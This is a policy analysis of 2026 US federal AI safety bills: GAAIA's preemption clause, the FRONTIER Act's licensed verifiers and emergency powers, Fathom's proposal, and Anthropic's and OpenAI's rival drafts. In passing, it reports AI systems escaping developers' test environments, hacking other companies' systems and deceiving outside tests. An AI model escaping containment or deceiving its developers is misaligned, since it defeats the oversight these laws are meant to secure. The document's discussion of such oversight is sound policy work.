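Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before Trahan agreed. Their GAAIA draft of 4 June 2026 would place new federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban, in Section 121 ("Federalization"), exempts generally applicable laws, common law claims such as product liability, and laws about the use or deployment of AI, according to the summary from Trahan's office.

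The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Almost everything a safety law might require of a developer happens during one of these activities.

Bullock examined GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating", which no court has interpreted because it appears in no existing preemption statute. He compared it with two phrases familiar to courts. It is narrower than "relating to", which some statutes use to preempt any state law connected to a subject. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court can check whether a state law names the subject. GAAIA's phrase is arguably broader, because a law can specifically regulate development without mentioning it.

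Bullock therefore expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in effect. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training by rewriting it as a rule about releasing the trained model.

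This reading would cover many more laws than the sponsors listed in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| State measure | Trahan's office | Bullock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws | "Federalized" | Preempted |
| California AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| California SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated media | Partly preempted | Not discussed |
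| Texas's AI act, which bans building systems intended to produce child abuse material, among other things | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
| Colorado SB 189, the milder successor to its law on algorithmic bias | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
| Child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Not listed | Uncertain |

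The chatbot laws are the hardest to classify. They apply to companies that operate chatbots, which seems to make them deployment laws, but an operator may be able to comply only by changing how the model is trained. Even for the frontier laws, accounts of the draft's effect conflicted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would leave laws such as Illinois's in place, although Trahan's office had named that law among those to be federalized. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

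Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. The ban would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expects more capable models to make stricter state laws politically possible. He proposed "one-to-one" preemption instead, under which Congress would displace state rules only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the three subjects on which it was enacting federal rules. He thought most of the AI safety groups opposing GAAIA would support such a clause or at least stop fighting it.

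### The campaign against the draft

A few days before Trahan released the draft, ARI, Brad Carson's group, ran advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The group failed to keep the ban out of the draft, but its advertisements were a warning that the clause would hurt her politically at home. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn federal law from a minimum standard for states into a maximum.

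More than 130 signatories then asked the leaders of both chambers to reject the draft outright, in a letter available as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They included large unions, child-safety campaigns, consumer organisations, songwriters and a dance association, and most were not AI groups. Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors, signed, but ARI, Encode and FLI did not. A coalition this wide is useful in Congress because nearly every member hears from at least one of these constituencies.

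The signatories mainly argued that nobody can separate development from deployment. If a state forbids a model to help a user build a biological weapon, the developer has to train the model to refuse. They cited a 2025 California bill that would have restricted the deployment of chatbots that posed certain risks to children. Its critics had complained that it would force companies to change how they trained and tested their models. Companies could make the same complaint in court under GAAIA, and a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years fighting it.

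The letter's point about litigation is strong because it holds even if the states would win most of the cases, but some of its other claims go too far. The signatories wrote that the clause was no narrower than its predecessors, but it lasted three years instead of ten and expressly preserved laws on deployment. They also listed state laws requiring self-driving cars to obey traffic rules, but a court could easily treat those as rules about using a car on a public road. Bullock, who also opposed the clause, thought its exceptions would save some laws that affect development only indirectly.

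Some on the right also opposed preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter". In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thought the draft left states most of their power over deployment but asked where development ends.

### The case for one national rule

A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If states impose different requirements on training, the developer has to satisfy all of them, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the other 49, whose voters had no say. Lawyers and compliance staff also take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Trahan's office gave the example of AB 2013, which requires open-source projects and small companies, as well as the largest laboratories, to publish summaries of their training data.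 GAAIA would have limited such reporting to frontier developers.

The sponsors also argued that states could help enforce a single federal standard. State attorneys general could have received the companies' confidential reports and sued under the federal law. The Washington Examiner noted, however, that the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

For frontier safety, the burden of complying with 50 different state regimes is still mostly hypothetical. Only three states have frontier safety laws, which closely resemble each other and place their heaviest duties on large companies. The argument for preemption is stronger for chatbots, hiring tools and watermarks, where state laws differ more. But GAAIA would have preempted those laws without providing a federal replacement for most of them.

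Trade groups wanted preemption without making large concessions. NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" that Trahan had obtained in return. This left the draft with critics on both sides and few organisations willing to use their influence to get it passed.

Some in the industry put money into elections instead. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours a single federal framework, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave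 $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which Carson had helped to found, so the fight over preemption was partly between AI companies. Congress left preemption out of the 2025 defence bill despite Leading the Future's funding.

### The narrower clause and the bills that followed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. Section 9 is close to what Bullock had asked for. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning frontier transparency, independent audits or incident reporting, the subjects the bill regulates. The summary from Trahan's office lists exceptions for generally applicable laws, rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchases of AI. The exception for minors addressed one of the most prominent complaints about GAAIA.

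The same summary says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive.

Several critics responded more favorably to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, considered it meaningfully better than GAAIA, according to *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A sponsor's collection of praise leaves out the harshest reviews, but these critics had found serious faults in the draft or had fought for the state laws the draft would displace.

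ARI was less satisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the state laws would fall immediately, while the federal market for private auditors would take years to set up. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also wanted the state laws to stay until their replacements were ready. Carson's other main objection was that the sponsors had made the ban permanent when they narrowed it, which matters a good deal if one expects the risks to grow.

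On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, who were working on their own framework. ARI (2026) published the letter. This time the main AI safety groups signed, including ARI, Encode, FLI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. So did Bores and eight groups that had also signed the letter against GAAIA. They described three demands as the minimum for any federal law:

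- The government, not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluations must be compulsory, and must cover models that companies use internally as well as those they release.
- Federal law must be a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced partly met the second demand but not the third. The signatories left whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots off their list of demands, though they said both deserved attention. This kept the list short enough for Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies to sign alongside groups worried about human extinction.

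Two months later, a bipartisan group in the House accepted the third demand. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set safety duties for frontier developers but let states go further. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to write its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

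### Campaigns, incidents and an election

The attempts at preemption in 2025 failed before the most alarming AI incidents occurred, so the credit belongs to the people who organised against them. These included advocacy groups, governors, attorneys general and state legislators. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and Blackburn alone may have mattered more than any letter.

The campaigns probably also helped narrow the preemption provision in July 2026. Trahan's office said the sponsors had used seven weeks of feedback to narrow it, which is strong evidence because the statement comes from a sponsor and refers to the specific provision. Trahan also thanked Public Knowledge, which suggests that group in particular had influence, but the record does not show who proposed the final wording.

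AI incidents explain the change less well. Trahan backed the earlier draft because she was alarmed by Mythos, and that draft contained the broad clause. Fear of advanced AI can therefore help preemption, by making a federal law seem urgent enough to justify overriding state laws. The escape of an AI system from its developer's test environment came too late to have had much effect on the July text. When the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that the escape had happened "just this week".

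By the autumn the incidents were helping the campaigns. The September signatories cited the summer's escapes as a reason not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones, and Jacobs complained of models that "hack other companies' systems". After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, and Obernolte's side will have less power to insist on preemption. Smith still thinks a federal standard could follow, but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

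## Fathom's independent verification proposal and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which contained the narrower preemption clause of July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire federally licensed private inspectors. Two scholars had described a similar system seven years earlier, and the nonprofit Fathom had been promoting a voluntary version of it.

### From regulatory markets to a voluntary certificate

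In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They thought legislators lacked the expertise to write good technical rules, and they did not trust companies to regulate themselves. Under their plan, a government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

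The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark relied on the government to catch lenient regulators by checking results. That could work well for car crashes, which quickly produce statistics, but it would work much less well for catastrophes, because a regulator could be lenient for years before one happened.

In 2025, while the Senate was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposed voluntary certification by "Independent Verification Organizations" (IVOs). A state or the federal government would set safety goals and authorise IVOs to develop ways of measuring whether a company had met them. Certified companies would get a seal of approval and possibly some protection from lawsuits.

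Fathom presented this as a way out of the preemption dispute. States could recognise one another's certificates, as they do driving licences, and a federal body such as NIST could later take over setting the goals. Fathom cited Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as smoke alarms, as one precedent. Fire insurers supported its early work because they had to pay for fires, but few buyers of AI have such a strong reason to insist on a certificate, so the legal protection was probably the main attraction for companies. Fathom is a charity and says it takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers, which is reassuring because it proposed a legal benefit for them.

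### California and Connecticut

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the plan in California's legislature in 2025 as SB 813. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, a company that proved it met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety, would get protection from certain legal risks. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who became a policy fellow at Fathom, helped come up with the idea.

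SB 813 stalled that year. A legal shield is hard to defend when the tests behind it are new, because a verifier's mistake could leave an injured person without compensation. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, argued that the system would carry less risk than the industry standard. This is plausible for companies that join, but a reckless company could stay out. Fathom planned to revise the legal protection and try again in several states.

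Virginia's governor signed a law in 2026 that only asks a state commission to study IVOs. Connecticut's legislature went further by passing HB 5222, which includes a pilot programme. According to Fathom, the state's consumer protection department would approve up to five IVOs, and companies that passed verification would get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That sounds weaker than a shield, because a court can weigh evidence of good practice and still rule against the company. A University of Connecticut institute would evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Hadfield praised the measure for turning independent verification into "a working framework", so her scholarship and Fathom's version are linked by her support as well as by their similarity.

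### Compulsory verification in the GAAIA draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan kept Fathom's name for the verifiers but proposed requiring companies to use them. Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required every large frontier developer to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI. According to DLA Piper, the IVO would have checked twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked, whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safety measures were good enough. Trahan's office argued that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", as Hadfield and Clark had also reasoned.

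The unusual name is fairly good evidence that the sponsors took the institution from Fathom, which had used the name in its publications and state campaigns. It is not evidence that Fathom wrote section 112. Even after the draft came out, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* described a system that companies "opt in" to. Fathom welcomed the growing agreement on independent verification among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the sponsors, but thought it would be harder to agree on what verification should look like.

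### Seven weeks of comments

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors rewrote the draft's frontier-model part as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The best-documented change is a narrower preemption clause, which Public Knowledge and Bullock had both wanted. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states in *ICYMI* that this change answered Public Knowledge's central concern. Nicholas Garcia, the group's senior policy counsel, then called the bill "the best proposal (so far)".

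Bullock's institute had also called for legislation after the government's improvised action against Anthropic in June. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an explicit emergency power, with hearings and time limits, and would rule out improvised alternatives. This is close to what the institute wanted, but the June episode was so prominent that the sponsors may have seen the need for legislation on their own.

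After the bill came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation and AVERI were still asking for a delay in preemption. AVERI also wanted the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. In reactions collected by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, AVERI wrote that the bill included "a lot of the feedback" from various groups, but it did not identify which changes, if any, it had suggested.

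It is not clear who proposed several other changes. The bill cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also requires developers to report deception by a model if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, but only the very largest would need an IVO. That limit may have been a concession to industry, since NetChoice had objected to the draft's audits.

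### Who the act covers and what they must do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports |
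| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Registration; safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said this approach would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a developer must exceed both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would need no framework, compliance auditor or IVO. This is a serious gap, because a company building a very powerful system for its own use might have little revenue. The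 Commerce Department could not close the gap by regulation, since the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Large developers would register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, pay a fee and file a statement naming their main owners, including anyone with at least 5 per cent of a privately held company. A developer without a current statement could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it broke this rule. The bill gives the Under Secretary no explicit power to reject a complete and accurate statement, so registration is not licensing.

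The safety framework would have to explain how the developer judges whether a model is dangerous, protects its weights and decides whether to use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, which California's law lacks. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings.

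An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an organisation would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, King praised this approach for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had already recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

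The 72-hour deadline would start once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe a critical safety incident had happened. The developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As in the draft, theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. Breaking these reporting rules, or the rules on frameworks and audits, could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could sue.

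### How an adverse assessment would play out

A developer that had earned $12 billion in three years, spent $30 billion on AI and trained a model above the computing threshold would have one year after the act became law to register, publish its framework and hire a compliance auditor. It would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client. If that licence came ten months after enactment, the developer could wait until month 22 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment report might not arrive until month 28. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

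Suppose the first report concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, and recommends that the developer stop accepting new customers for the model until it has strengthened them. The next month might go like this:

- Day 0: The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time.
- Day 14: The developer's written reply to the IVO is due. It proposes a cheaper fix and keeps accepting customers.
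- Day 21: The IVO's signed opinion on the reply is due. It calls the fix inadequate.
- Day 30: The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The bill does not state what happens after a developer fails an assessment, so whether the failure had any force would depend largely on regulations that nobody has written. A developer could owe $10 million for publishing the report ten days late, but might owe nothing for rejecting the IVO's advice if it met every deadline. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and is supposed to write rules on when a developer must correct a fault. Rejecting the IVO's recommendations might also break the law if the developer had promised to follow them in its own framework, because it has to comply with that framework.

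Samuel Hammond, King's colleague at the foundation, described the bill as "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" that would inform Congress, the courts and the public without micromanaging developers. Disclosure might put some pressure on developers, because an adverse report would worry customers and could help an injured person sue. The bill does not give developers the protection from lawsuits that Fathom had once suggested. But disclosure is a weak check on a developer that thinks it is close to a breakthrough worth more than its reputation.

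### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

If the IVO decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could issue the order first if the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could not review a provisional order unless the developer brought a constitutional claim, but the order would expire after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing on the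 tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order.

A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington. Violating either kind of order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was deliberate, up to ten years in prison.

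The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from the kind of improvised action Anthropic faced in June. It would also leave a gap between emergencies and routine oversight. If an IVO found a serious danger that would take a year to develop, the Secretary might not be able to call it imminent, and the developer could still reject the IVO's advice.

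### Paying the verifier and measuring the risk

Each developer would choose and pay the IVO that judges it, so Bullock's worry about undemanding auditors applies here too. The bill bars compliance auditors from cross-ownership and from fees that depend on results, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. This is surprising, because the IVO makes the more subjective judgment.

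In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight "begins too late" without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires very large developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not list breaching this duty among the offences that carry fines. The list includes a subsection about how state attorneys general sign up for reports, which imposes no duty on developers. This looks like a drafting mistake that the sponsors could easily fix.

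Fathom proposes to keep verifiers independent by separating the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard, and by making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", in Freedman's words. The FRONTIER Act does this mainly through the threat of losing a licence. It also sends verifiers' reports straight to the government, so a developer could not withhold a bad one, and requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent. These precautions are sensible, but their effectiveness would depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke the licence of a verifier that a powerful company liked.

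Courts would add little discipline, because the bill gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom first suggested legal protection for AI companies, but the bill gives it to their verifiers instead. Without immunity, few organisations might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives verifiers less reason to be careful, so the government would have to supervise them more closely.

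Measurement may be an even harder problem than independence. Under the act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose an IVO has to decide whether a model has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths in the first case and 100 in the second. No existing test can reliably tell these cases apart, and the IVO would also need to estimate the value of everything useful the model might do. A very useful model could pass despite a fairly high risk, even though most of the people at risk had no say.

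Freedman acknowledges that AI "is hard to measure". He thinks this is a reason to favour IVOs, because competing experts can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. That is a good argument for letting methods change, but it does not settle how an IVO should judge a model before good methods exist. Until then, two honest verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

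### The missing whistleblower protection

Employees often learn about a problem before any auditor does. The GAAIA draft would have prohibited AI companies from retaliating against whistleblowers and given employees rights they could not sign away. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called this the draft's best-thought-out provision. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but it would not prohibit companies from firing or otherwise retaliating against employees who do.

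Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would fill this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

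Obernolte probably did not drop the whistleblower protection out of opposition, since he had helped introduce the House version of Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act contains only the parts of the draft that deal with commerce, and employment law usually goes to a different House committee, so leaving the protection out may have made the bill easier to advance. Without it, the act's incident reports would depend more on companies' honesty. State protections such as California's might survive, since the preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers.

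### The updated version

The House sent H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on the day sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had been pushing for a markup that month. After the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. The introduced bill would require OpenAI to report a loss of control but sets no specific standard for the environments in which companies test their models.

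Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bullock, who admired the FRONTIER Act, had warned in July that passing such a bill "still seems like a pretty heavy lift".

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Sara Jacobs and her colleagues published their outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan House proposal. H.R. 9925 will expire at the end of this Congress unless it becomes law, so the updated text will probably matter most as a starting point for the next Congress.

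## Anthropic's draft bill and the rival bills of late 2026

Anthropic, one of the companies Obernolte and Trahan wanted to regulate, had been showing a confidential rival bill to congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Three people had described the effort to Politico anonymously, and an Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Center for AI Policy had also offered lawmakers a draft bill in 2024, but unlike Anthropic, it had no products that its bill would restrict.

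### How the draft would work

Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft relies on private inspectors. Its independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own fitness for the work, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need a licence that the government could revoke. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

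An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator that noticed a serious danger early in a two-month review might not have to report it for weeks. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the verifier decides that the risk exists.

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny quotes Politico's list of qualifying causes, which are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

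Politico noted that the language mirrors California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk mainly to determine what developers must document and report, while Anthropic's draft would use the same numbers to limit when the government could intervene. A model that seemed likely to help someone kill 40 people would fall below the threshold unless it also endangered a great deal of property.

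*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Commerce could not block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's report. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). That is unusually demanding, because courts reviewing an agency's decision normally accept factual findings that have reasonable support.

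If an evaluator reported that a model already in use could help a novice make a biological weapon, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model that day if the danger left no time for a hearing. The developer would then contest the order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce's lawyers would first have to assemble technical evidence and persuade a judge, and the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled.

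Much like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

By the autumn, states had more to lose from such a clause. California's SB 813, Fathom's plan for independent verifiers, had stalled in 2025, but Governor Newsom signed a version in 2026. It requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, verification organisations that will assess new frontier models, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

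### The objections, and Anthropic's answer

AI safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, reacted angrily. Encode's Nathan Calvin, whose group had sponsored SB 53 with Anthropic's support, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the judge to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. LawAI's Charlie Bullock expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, a concern he had also raised about GAAIA.

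Hashim also criticised the draft for being rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose their power to act, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI said that a bill displacing so many state laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Fixed rules are especially unsuitable for AI, given that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks it might be fully able to improve itself within about a year.

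Hashim said the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and Calvin thought it probably would. The answer depends on what the government can lawfully do now. The draft would give officials a clear but difficult way to obtain a blocking order, and would rule out improvised measures such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. If the courts would have upheld that action, the draft would weaken the government's position. The FRONTIER Act would also rule out improvised measures, but it would give the Secretary a faster power in exchange.

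Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy framework written as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of offices already working on the subject, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a circulated bill is rarely a company's ideal, but objected that it still shows lawmakers what the company would settle for and so becomes a starting point for bargaining.

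Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document, that the preemption wording was too broad, and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His remarks fit poorly with the spokesperson's October statement, which described the bill's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

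The draft also followed Anthropic's June framework only loosely. The framework proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with government power to block or reverse deployments that failed. Quartz (2026) reported that it would have left state rules in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The October draft kept a power to block deployments, but gave the decision to a judge and limited it to imminent catastrophes. It also proposed overriding state laws in return for weaker federal rules than the framework had described.

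### OpenAI's framework and its lobbying

OpenAI published its own framework on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, goes through OpenAI's framework clause by clause. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the main state laws and then displace state rules on "the same frontier safety risks". CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, and large developers would hire an outside auditor every year.

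CAISI could not stop a release, whatever its compulsory evaluation found, although the requirement sounds stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. CAISI's staff and budget would therefore limit how much the requirement mattered, and Congress had given CAISI very little money. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to develop its test methods with the companies it would test.

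Khan's main objection was that if preemption came first, state laws would disappear years before the federal system worked. Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and there are very few qualified auditors. She also noted that "severe risk" is undefined, although the evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability provisions all depend on it. She suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, direct government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

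The framework contains one commitment that could cost OpenAI a lot of money, which is to accept liability for severe harm without blanket protection from lawsuits. But it states this only as a principle, with no draft legal text, and Khan thinks much of the framework's force would depend on how Congress wrote it into law.

OpenAI lobbied more urgently in September. On the 9th, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that Congress needed "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", and the company emailed congressional offices the same day urging them to pass a safety law. According to LaCasse, OpenAI's strategy also included supporting some state bills, shared industry standards, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company that asks Congress to act quickly and offers a ready-made framework has a good chance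 of deciding what the law says, particularly in the last weeks of a session.

### The Senate talks

The most promising bill that month was a Senate bill that nobody outside the negotiations had seen in full. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

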